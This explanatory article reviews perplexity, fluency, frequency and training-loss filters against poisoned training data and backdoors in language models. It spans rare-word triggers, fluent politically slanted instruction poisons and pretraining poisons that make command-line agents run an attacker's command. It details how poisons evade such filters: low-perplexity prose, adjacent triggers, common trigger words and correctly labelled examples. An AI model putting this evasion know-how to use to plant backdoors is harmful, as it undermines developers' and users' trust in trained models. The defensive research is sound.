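# Perplexity and Fluency Filters Against Fluent Poisoned Training Examples

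## Poisoned training examples and what perplexity measures

A perplexity filter, or fluency filter, discards training text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Security researchers adopted it as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Early attacks inserted stray strings such as "cf" into otherwise normal sentences, and these are easy to spot because almost no real sentence contains them. Many later attacks use ordinary prose, so a filter's usefulness depends on whether an attacker needs improbable text.

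A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has planted or altered to make the trained model behave in a way the attacker chose. Attackers can post poisoned text on the public web, where developers collect data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They can also contribute to the datasets that developers use for later stages, since outsiders often write or upload these. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

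### A film review and a politician

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave the classic demonstration in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, using BERT, a language model that developers of the time adapted to classify text, here as positive or negative film reviews. The backdoored model put the chance that a scathing review of a "lifeless movie" was positive at 0.10%. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the figure to 100%. Their other triggers were "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". All five are rare-token triggers, meaning out-of-place strings that hardly ever occur in normal writing. A common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text and give it away, and later training on clean data would overwrite the association. Rare tokens avoid both problems, but perplexity filters exploit their rarity to detect them.

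The attacker in that study gave the victim a trained model rather than a dataset. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data. Changing only the data can also give the attacker control over a model's output. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, trained BERT on film reviews, some of which contained a rare word and carried the label the attacker wanted. Each update on such a review strengthens the link between the word and the label, and no clean review weakens it because none contains the word. The trained model gave the attacker's label to every test review containing the word. It classified 90.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 92.2% for a model trained without the poisoned reviews.

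The second example contains no odd words. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned the data for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests using pairs of instructions and responses. They replaced 52 of the roughly 52,000 training pairs for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with requests about Joe Biden and answers slanted against him. This changed 0.1% of the data and raised the share of negative answers to new questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 poisoned pairs, the share reached 44.5%, while GPT-4's ratings of answers to general requests went from 5.1 to 5.0 out of ten.

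The trigger here is a topic, which users supply by asking about Biden. The poisoned pairs are grammatical questions with grammatical answers. A fluent poison is a poisoned example whose whole text reads as natural language.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe an attack by the share of the training data it required. For a large model, even 0.1% is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish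 after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, which are the words and word fragments a language model processes.

Each of these documents contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, so they were not fluent. The experiment shows how few documents a simple backdoor can need, but not that 250 documents could get past a filter. A filter would very probably catch the ones used here.

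The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed depends considerably on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

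In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pursued the harder goal of getting a model that operates a computer's command line to run the attacker's command when it meets the trigger. They placed 2,500 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, then gave the model clean post-training. In a single training run, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, still only 0.1% of the corpus, the rate was about 10% for a rare-string trigger and 93% for a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths. The most effective poison stated the attacker's rule in plain prose, in documents such as a software change note, and worked better than poison that imitated chat transcripts.

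Adding clean data can also make poisoned examples take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. The poisoned lists looked harmless individually, and training on them alone suggested they were harmless, which is a problem for any filter that inspects examples one at a time.

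### Perplexity

A language model reads text from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity condenses the probabilities of the tokens that did come next into one number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N:

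PPL = exp( −(1/N) × [ ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁) ] )

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Dividing by N allows comparison between texts of different lengths. Higher perplexity means less predictable text. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as one drawn from ten equally likely tokens.

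The middle column shows the probabilities a model might assign to the words in "The film was very funny", with each word treated as one token. The right-hand column shows the probabilities after someone inserts "cf". All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Original sentence | With "cf" inserted |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| cf | – | 0.00001 |
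| very | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| funny | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The five original probabilities multiply to 0.00001. The negative logarithm of that product is 11.51, a fifth of which is 2.303, so the perplexity is exp(2.303), or 10. Adding "cf" lowers the product to 0.00000000002. The negative logarithm is then 24.64, a sixth of which is 4.106, and the perplexity is 60.7. Most of the rise comes from "cf" itself, and a little comes from "very", which is harder to predict after a nonsense word.

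Removing "cf" brings the perplexity back down by 50.7. That fall is the word's suspicion score, the quantity on which the ONION filter relies.

One strange word raises perplexity less in a longer text, because the ordinary words outweigh it. Adding the same "cf" to a 100-word review that also starts at a perplexity of 10, with the same effect on the next word, raises the review's perplexity only to about 11.1. The documents of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, end in tokens drawn evenly at random from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. No model can predict such draws better than chance, so the perplexity of those passages is at least about 200,000.

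Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is under a particular model. A false or slanted sentence can be highly predictable, and correct code or a sentence in a language that was rare in the model's training data can have high perplexity.

### From a score to a filter

Building a filter starts with choosing the scoring model, the language model that computes the perplexities. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right. BERT is unsuitable because it fills in blanks using the words on both sides, and Hugging Face notes that perplexity is not well defined for such models. The scoring model can differ from the model being trained and is usually much smaller, because it has to process all the training data.

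The filter then scores each example. This is straightforward for a film review. When an example contains an instruction and a response, the developer has to decide whether to score the instruction, the response or both together. A strange word in one may barely change the average over both.

The developer then sets a threshold using data believed to be clean. One simple rule is to flag anything that scores above 99% of the clean examples. Qi and colleagues, who scored single words, made their threshold as low as they could without hurting the classifier's accuracy on normal text. Either way, the threshold is reliable only if the clean sample resembles the incoming data. If the sample is newspaper English and the incoming data includes chat logs and source code, the 99% rule will flag far more than 1% of the incoming data. Souly and colleagues also point out that real-world data is full of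 anomalies, so searching for improbable tokens will produce false alarms.

Finally, the filter can discard the whole flagged example or delete only the suspicious words. Deleting words saves the rest of a good example when the filter is wrong, but it can leave part of a trigger behind. This happened to Qi and colleagues when the trigger was an entire inserted sentence. Their filter deleted some of its words, and those that remained still worked as a trigger.

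### Measuring whether it works

Two of the four measures that recur in this literature are the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither means much without the other. Because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones, even a small false-positive rate can remove many clean examples.

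The other two describe the trained model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Both need some adapting when the model writes text instead of choosing a label. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues count an untriggered output as accurate if it stays in English. In their gibberish experiments, they measure success by the perplexity of what the model writes after the trigger, which is different from using perplexity to score the training data.

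A good detection rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the attack's success depends on how many poisoned examples get through. Suppose, going by the pretraining result above, that 100 surviving documents are harmless and 250 are not. To get down to 100, a filter needs a detection rate of 60% if the attacker plants 250 documents, 96% if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude from their own attack that filters need near-perfect recall when a small amount of poison suffices. They add that poison in plain prose has few anomalies for a filter to detect.

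A filter can screen the training data or the inputs at test time. Screening the training data is meant to stop the backdoor from forming, but only someone who controls the training can do it. A company that downloads a finished model, as in the scenario of Kurita and colleagues, never sees the poisoned data. Screening inputs at test time leaves the backdoor in the model and is meant to keep the trigger from reaching it. Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to screen inputs, because this works on a model from any source, but they also tried it on training data.

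Results from one setting do not carry over to the other. At test time the filter has access only to the input, so it cannot use a slanted response to detect the poison, and the detection rate is measured over triggered inputs instead of poisoned training examples. If the trigger is something users type for their own reasons, such as a politician's name or a file path, deleting it also damages the request.

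## Removing the words that make a sentence improbable

ONION deletes suspicious words and keeps the rest of the text. Qi and colleagues designed it when almost every known backdoor attack on text inserted a word or sentence unrelated to the surrounding text. They reasoned that such an insertion makes a sentence less fluent, so deleting it should sharply lower the perplexity.

### Scoring each word by deletion

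For a sentence of n words, the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀.
2. The filter deletes the first word, and GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the remainder, p₁. The filter then restores the first word, deletes the second to get p₂, and continues to the end of the sentence.
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. The filter removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes what remains to the classifier.

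A high score means the sentence is much more predictable without the word. Many ordinary words score below zero because deleting them makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Qi and colleagues tuned the threshold on clean validation sentences. They suggest a threshold of zero for users with no clean data, which removes every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all.

In an August 2021 preprint, Qi and colleagues worked through a film review that begins "Arnold's jump from little screen to big". The attacker has inserted "mn" near the end, so that it reads "frowns on mn more than a few faces". The filter removes the two words that exceed its threshold, "mn" and "screen". Removing "mn" keeps the backdoor from activating. "Screen" is an ordinary word removed by mistake, but losing it does not change the classification.

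The version published that November shows the same review without the trigger, where "screen" scores 14.68. In other reviews, the triggers "mb", "mn" and "tq" score 86.88, 148.78 and 211.49. But "soccer" scores 86.90 in the clean sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", so no single threshold can remove that "mb" and keep "soccer". Most of the non-trigger words that ONION removes are rare words, which GPT-2 predicts poorly even where they belong.

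### Results on reviews, tweets and news

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets of short texts: 9,612 sentences from film reviews (SST-2), 14,102 from Twitter, labelled as offensive or not (OffensEval), and 30,399 from news articles on four topics (AG News). They attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. They tested BERT right after poisoning and again after further training on clean data.

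The five attacks tested against ONION all insert text. BadNet inserts rare words, and two variants of it insert words of medium or high frequency. RIPPLES, from Kurita and colleagues, also inserts rare words but modifies the training procedure. InSent inserts a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". Averaged over all the combinations tested, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point.

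The table gives the fall in attack success rate, in percentage points, for BERT straight after poisoning. Before filtering, each of these attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time.

| Dataset | Trigger words per text | Rare words | Medium-frequency words | Common words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 54.7 | 24.4 |
| OffensEval | 3 | 47.3 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 41.3 |
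| AG News | 5 | 47.7 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 63.4 |

Using common words as triggers gives the attacker little protection, because a common word in the wrong place is still improbable. An inserted sentence works better because its words make one another predictable, so removing any one of them barely changes the perplexity. Surprisingly, among single-word triggers, ONION did worst against rare words on tweets and news, where each text contained several of them. Perhaps one surviving rare word is enough to activate the backdoor, while more than one common word may have to survive because common words also appear in clean training texts.

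Qi and colleagues looked most closely at BadNet on film reviews. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, a recall of 75.66%. Its precision was 56.19%, so about 44% of the words it removed from those sentences were not triggers. The attack succeeded every time the filter left the trigger in, no matter how many other words it removed, but only 18.12% of the time when the filter removed the trigger. Some of those remaining successes are ordinary classification errors, since the classifier also gets about 9% of normal reviews wrong.

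Together these counts give an attack success rate of 38.05%, a fall of 61.95 points. The preprint reports that figure, but the published version gives 59.70 in its main results and keeps the old counts in its breakdown, so the two differ slightly.

ONION deleted at least one word from 77.7% of the triggered sentences and 28.8% of the clean ones. These deletions rarely changed the classifier's prediction for a clean review, but a developer who discarded every sentence ONION altered would lose more than a quarter of the clean data while removing most of the triggered sentences.

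These results depend heavily on the threshold. On the film reviews, lowering it from the tuned value to zero increased the average drop in attack success from 44 points to 58, and the average loss of clean accuracy from 1.4 points to 2.2. Against RIPPLES, the drop in attack success increased from 38 points to 83. Later studies have chosen their own values. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses zero, and *ConfGuard* (2025) uses five. A poor score for ONION as a baseline may therefore partly reflect the choice of threshold.

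ONION's performance has not become more uniform with newer language models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports results on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type. After ONION had cleaned the inputs, the CBA attack still succeeded between 1.6% and 50.2% of the time, and the Sleeper attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. GPT-2 did the scoring in every test, so the wide range for CBA reflects differences between the models under attack.

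### Telling rare words from misplaced ones

The "soccer" example points to a weakness in the suspicion score, which is high for uncommon words as well as for words that do not belong in the sentence.

Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022) found in *MSDT* that ONION, with its threshold at zero, sometimes removed ordinary words along with the trigger. In one review, the trigger "mb" appeared between "airport" and "security", and ONION removed all three words. A trigger makes the word after it harder to predict, so its neighbours can look suspicious too. In another review, the trigger "tq" split the film title "I Am Sam", and ONION removed the trigger, the whole title, the word "clue" and the full stop.

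Roh and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with BERT. They scored each sentence by hiding each word in turn, having BERT predict it from the words on both sides, and adding up the log-probabilities. They then deleted words whose removal produced an unusual total. On AG News this cut the attack success rate by 78.0 points, compared with 47.7 for ONION, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 0.4 for ONION. The comparison is slightly unfair to ONION. Roh and colleagues give its threshold as zero throughout, yet their AG News figures match those that Qi and colleagues obtained with a tuned threshold.

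*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts directly for a word's rarity. It uses models that fill in many hidden words at once instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can estimate a word's probability with the rest of the prompt visible (c) and with everything hidden (m). The method scores the word as m / (m + c). A rare word that suits its sentence has a low m but a higher c, so it scores near zero. A word that the context makes less likely scores above one half.

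Wang and colleagues multiply this by a measure of how much the model's output changes when they hide the word. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined score detected 99.3% of triggered inputs, while the best of seven existing defences they adapted for comparison detected 54.8%. The method needs the backdoored model, so it can screen inputs to a finished model but cannot clean a dataset before training.

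### Cleaning the training data

ONION can also delete words from the training examples before a model learns from them. Qi and colleagues tried this on only one dataset, the film reviews, in an appendix to the August 2021 preprint. They dropped the experiment from the published version, which tests ONION only on inputs to a trained model.

For BERT, cleaning the training data cut the attack success rate by 86.72 points for BadNet, 80.10 points for medium-frequency triggers and 76.73 points for high-frequency triggers. These cuts are all larger than those from cleaning test inputs, and clean accuracy changed by about a point at most. This is likely because every trigger missed at test time activates the backdoor, while a trigger missed in training is only one example among many. A review that has lost its trigger still has the attacker's wrong label, but it no longer links the trigger to that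 label.

This advantage probably shrinks as the attacker plants more poisoned examples. If ONION missed a quarter of the triggers in training data, as it did in test inputs, an attacker who planted 1,000 of them would keep about 250. That many were enough to install a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, although their models and backdoor were very different.

The training-data variant cut the inserted-sentence attack's success rate by only 2.97 points because the filter left part of the sentence behind, and the model learned the leftover words as the trigger. For example, if the filter deletes "3D" from "I watched this 3D movie" but keeps "I watched this", those three words still appear in many poisoned reviews, always with the attacker's label. The full sentence contains the same words, so inserting it at test time activates the backdoor.

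Discarding the whole example would have avoided this. An older defence called BKI does so by looking for words that recur and strongly influence the classifier, then dropping every training example that contains them. It cut the success rate of the inserted sentence by 13.52 points, compared with 2.97, but the attack still worked most of the time. It cut BadNet's success rate by only 20.9 points.

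### Several trigger words together

ONION scores each word on the assumption that the rest of the sentence is normal. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *BadPre*. They poisoned BERT during pretraining so that classifiers built on it would inherit the backdoor, then ran ONION on three classification tasks. The filter restored the classifiers to their accuracy on clean text when each sentence contained one trigger word. When two trigger words appeared side by side, accuracy stayed far below that level because ONION removed only one of them in most sentences.

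The made-up sentence from the previous section, "The film was very funny", helps to show why. Its perplexity is 10, and inserting "cf" raises it to 60.7. Now suppose that "mb" follows "cf", and that on its own it would have the same effect as "cf". The outcome depends on how surprising the scoring model finds a second nonsense string straight after the first:

- If it gives "mb" a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity is about 175. Deleting either string lowers it to 60.7, so both have a suspicion score of about 114 and the filter removes both.
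- If it gives "mb" a probability of 0.02, because one odd string often follows another, the perplexity is 59.0. Deleting either string raises it slightly, to 60.7. Both scores are negative and the filter keeps both, although deleting the pair would bring the perplexity down to 10.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 10, which they describe as the strictest setting, but a threshold of zero removes more words. Their experiment may therefore understate what ONION can do. A lower threshold would still not help in the second case above, where both scores are below zero.

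The natural remedy is to delete several words at once. Qi and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps sixty shortened versions of the sentence and recombines the most fluent ones for up to twenty rounds. On AG News, it cut the success rate of five rare trigger words against BERT by 78.9 points, compared with 47.7 for ordinary ONION. It cut the success rate of the inserted sentence by 91.3 points, compared with 63.4 for ordinary ONION. But it also deleted more ordinary words. On film reviews, it lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned BERT by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for ordinary ONION. Qi and colleagues judged it no better overall and too slow to be practical.

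### Long texts

A strange word's suspicion score falls as the text gets longer, because the ordinary words outweigh it. The invented "cf" scores 50.7 in the five-word sentence but only about 0.5 in a 228-word review.

Reviews from the film site IMDB average that last length. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran ONION on them in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*. It lowered the attack success rate by less than 0.2 points for every attack they tried, including one that placed five rare words in each review. On the short sentences of SST-2, it lowered the rate by an average of 45 points.

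A lower threshold might have helped. Ordinary words also score lower in a long text, so a threshold suited to short sentences is too high. Li and colleagues allowed the filter to reduce clean accuracy by up to two points on validation data, but accuracy on the IMDB test reviews fell by only 0.3 points, which suggests that they could have lowered the threshold further.

Long texts also require a lot of computation. ONION runs GPT-2 once on the full text and once more for each word. A 1,000-word web page therefore takes 1,001 passes over about a million words in total, whereas a filter that scores the whole page at once takes one pass over 1,000 words.

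Li and colleagues timed ONION against their own method, AttDef, which runs the classifier forwards and backwards once to estimate how much each word contributed to its decision. These are the average times per text:

| Dataset | Average length in words | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19.2 | 0.99 s | 0.26 s |
| OLID (tweets) | 25.1 | 1.26 s | 0.27 s |
| AG News | 32.2 | 1.86 s | 0.26 s |
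| IMDB | 228.3 | 1.98 s | 0.47 s |

ONION's running time does not grow in proportion to text length here, perhaps because a graphics processor can score many shortened versions at once. At one to two seconds per example, the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca instruction dataset would still take 14 to 29 hours. That is practical for fine-tuning data, but hardly for a pretraining corpus.

### Counting words across the whole dataset

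ONION examines each text separately, so it cannot detect that the same odd word appears in hundreds of them. Yet a model learns to respond to a trigger through repetition. A screen that needs less compute checks for this repetition by comparing how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset believed to be clean.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a screen of this type on instruction-tuning data. They divided each word's count in the suspect data by its count in ordinary Alpaca examples, replacing any Alpaca count of zero with one, and flagged examples based on these ratios. They set the threshold so that the screen flagged 5% of Dolly, a different instruction dataset.

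Suppose the two datasets are the same size, and "cf" appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference. Its ratio is 500. If "film" appears 4,200 times in the suspect data and 4,000 times in the reference, its ratio is 1.05. The screen needs no language model, and the length of a text or a second trigger word next to the first doesn't affect the counts.

The method needs a suitable reference dataset. Comparing a medical dataset with general instructions, for example, will produce high ratios for hundreds of drug names. Draganov and colleagues also tried an idealised version whose reference was a clean copy of the same dataset, which a real defender would rarely have.

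When the data comes with labels, the dataset can act as its own reference. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared how often each word occurs in positive and in negative film reviews:

LLR(w) = ln [ P(w | target class) / P(w | other classes) ]

The target class is the answer the attacker wants, and a defender who does not know it tries each class in turn. Raghuram and colleagues added the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels unchanged. A small instruction-following model trained on this data classified 94% of negative reviews containing the word as positive. "Seriously" had the highest log ratio of any word in the dataset, 2.71, meaning it was about 15 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones.

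The next word scored 2.34, which means it was about 10 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. Words of praise are also much more common in positive reviews, so a high ratio alone does not prove poisoning. Raghuram and colleagues therefore also inserted each of the highest-scoring words into negative reviews and checked whether the trained model changed its answer. "Seriously" changed far more answers than the other candidates. This test provides much stronger evidence, but a developer can run it only after training a model on the suspect data.

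Detection was harder when the attacker also changed the labels, because such an attack needs far fewer poisoned examples. In one experiment, 20 were enough, or 0.2% of the data. Fewer poisoned examples mean fewer extra occurrences of the trigger, so Raghuram and colleagues had to accept a lower ratio and test more candidate words.

An attacker can also choose a trigger word that is already common in the training data. If a word already occurs 10,000 times, 250 poisoned examples raise its count by 2.5%, which no practical threshold would flag. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), a study of attacks on the numerical representations that models learn for words, describes an attack that limits how many occurrences of a word it adds, based on how common the word already was. It also notes that a sudden burst of a new word is not suspicious in itself, since words such as "covfefe" became popular on Twitter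 almost overnight. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that their count-based screen stops standard poisons, but it failed against covert instruction data with no telltale vocabulary.

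## Ranking whole examples by perplexity or training loss

A simpler kind of filter gives each training example a single score and discards the highest-scoring examples. This takes less compute than ONION's word-by-word scoring, and discarding a whole example removes its entire trigger.

### Which text to score, and with which model

An instruction-tuning example consists of an input x and a response y. A filter can score it in three ways:

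- **Input perplexity** is the perplexity of x alone, under a scoring model that has not seen the suspect data.
- **Response perplexity** comes from the same kind of model, which reads x first, but only the tokens of y count towards the average.
- **Training loss** also measures how improbable y is given x, but under a model that has trained on the suspect data.

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in y, and response perplexity is its exponential, so the two would rank examples identically under the same model. Their rankings differ when they are computed with models that have learned different things from the data being scored.

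Suppose an attacker labels the review "I hated every minute" as positive. The review is ordinary English, so its input perplexity doesn't reveal the attack. A model that can classify reviews might give the label "positive" a probability of 0.02, which makes the response perplexity 50 and the loss 3.91. If that model then trains on many such examples, the probability might rise to 0.9 and the loss fall to 0.11. Response perplexity can also be computed for longer answers. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) uses the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to compute it for slanted responses.

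### Ungrammatical poisons among difficult sentences

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, poisoned a film-review classifier so that it would label negative reviews as positive if they contained the title "James Bond: No Time to Die". None of their 50 poisoned examples contained the title, so searching for it would not find them. Replacing the title with other words left many examples ungrammatical, such as "J flows brilliant is great". The trained classifier labelled 49% of negative reviews that mentioned the film as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 points.

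Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-2 on all 6,970 training sentences and ranked them from highest to lowest perplexity. Averaged over three trigger phrases, the top 622 sentences, about 9% of the data, included only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, even though a perplexity filter should do well against text like this. The detection rate was 36%, at a false-positive rate of 8.7%. The ranking did better than chance, since 622 sentences picked at random would have included four or five poisoned examples. But a developer would have to read or discard about 34 clean sentences for each poisoned one it caught.

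One reason is that many of the clean sentences are hard to predict. Wallace and colleagues give the example "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites". Few sentences open with "appropriately", and nothing before "#9" makes it likely. In a sentence this short, each improbable word strongly affects the average. The poisoned examples kept stretches of normal English. One ends "is a big fat waste of time", and those predictable words lower its perplexity.

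Newer scoring models do not necessarily help. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B all gave poisoned inputs a lower average perplexity than clean ones. The attack appended the original instruction to each poisoned input, and repeated text is easy for language models to predict.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 to score poisoned examples for three tasks. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the trigger was the formatting of the answer options. In TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, the trigger was the topic of AI. In FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the trigger was a request about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example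 scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The poisoned inputs were the more predictable ones in every task, so a filter that removes high scores would mostly remove clean data.

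Poison already on the web can also have low perplexity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that feeds flawed text and code to web crawlers that collect training data. Human annotators found errors such as invented facts and broken logic in 69.6% of the text documents they checked. Yet the median perplexity of Poison Fountain's text was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, a curated collection of real web pages.

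### Using training loss to find wrong labels

Input perplexity ignores the response, which is where many poisoned examples are wrong. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used training loss instead. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. These included 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. After ten epochs (passes through the data), the model misclassified an average of 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond across thirteen tasks it had not trained on.

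To build the filter, Wan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for only two epochs, then ranked every training example by its loss. The top 6.3% contained half of the poisoned examples. Given the dataset's size, that is a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Removing this 6.3% and retraining cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%.

This is a considerable improvement, but 50 poisoned examples remained and still affected more than a third of the triggered inputs. Stopping the original training after two epochs instead of ten gave a misclassification rate of 21.4% but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Both defences rely on the model learning the normal task before it learns the backdoor.

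That also makes the filter very sensitive to which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, computes the losses. The table shows how much of the training set Wan and colleagues would have had to remove to catch half of the poisoned examples.

| Scoring checkpoint | Share of training set removed |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the ranking was slightly worse than removing examples at random, which would catch half of the poisons by removing half of the data.

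These invented losses help explain the pattern. Each cell gives the probability the model assigns to the dataset's label, followed by the loss.

| Example | Before fine-tuning | After two epochs | After six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear review, correct label | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.02) |
| Mixed review, correct label | 0.25 (1.39) | 0.55 (0.60) | 0.75 (0.29) |
| Negative James Bond review, labelled positive | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.99 (0.01) |

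Before fine-tuning, the model has not learned the task, so every label is fairly surprising and the losses are close together. After two epochs it has learned what positive and negative reviews look like, and the wrong label has a noticeably higher loss. By the sixth epoch it has also learned to associate "James Bond" with the positive label. The poisoned example now has the lowest loss of the three, while the mixed review is still difficult.

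The best checkpoint depends on the data, the learning rate and the attack. Wan and colleagues could compare checkpoints because they knew which examples they had poisoned. A developer without this knowledge cannot measure the detection rate or tell from the losses alone whether the model has already learned a backdoor.

### Poisons with correct labels

A high loss is a natural sign of a wrong label, but an attacker can also use correctly labeled examples. Wan and colleagues planted positive texts about James Bond, most of them only mildly positive, with positive labels. With 100 of these texts, the model misclassified 55.6% of negative texts about James Bond, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%. With 100 wrongly labeled texts, it misclassified 92.8%. An attacker who uses correct labels therefore needs more examples, but each one would pass a human check of its label.

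Such an example resembles the mixed review in the table above. Its label agrees with the text, so learning the normal task lowers its loss. Its remaining loss comes from the text being a borderline case, and clean datasets contain many of those. The 6.3% result applies only to wrong labels, and the filter would probably have to remove more data to catch half of the correctly labelled poisons.

### When poisoned examples have the lowest loss

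Other researchers have found that models learn the backdoor first, which reverses the ranking. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss of image classifiers under nine attacks. In every case the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) describes the same pattern in BERT on film reviews.

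Wu and colleagues repeated the loss ranking on their three tasks, using a model fine-tuned for two epochs, the number that had worked best for Wan and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for the other two tasks. Nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

The attacks differ in ways that could account for this. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, all the poisoned examples in a task had the same simple target behaviour, such as answering "negative" or refusing, which a model can learn quickly. Wan and colleagues spread 100 examples over five datasets with different label sets, and each label contradicted the text. Two epochs of training also involve more updates when the dataset is larger.

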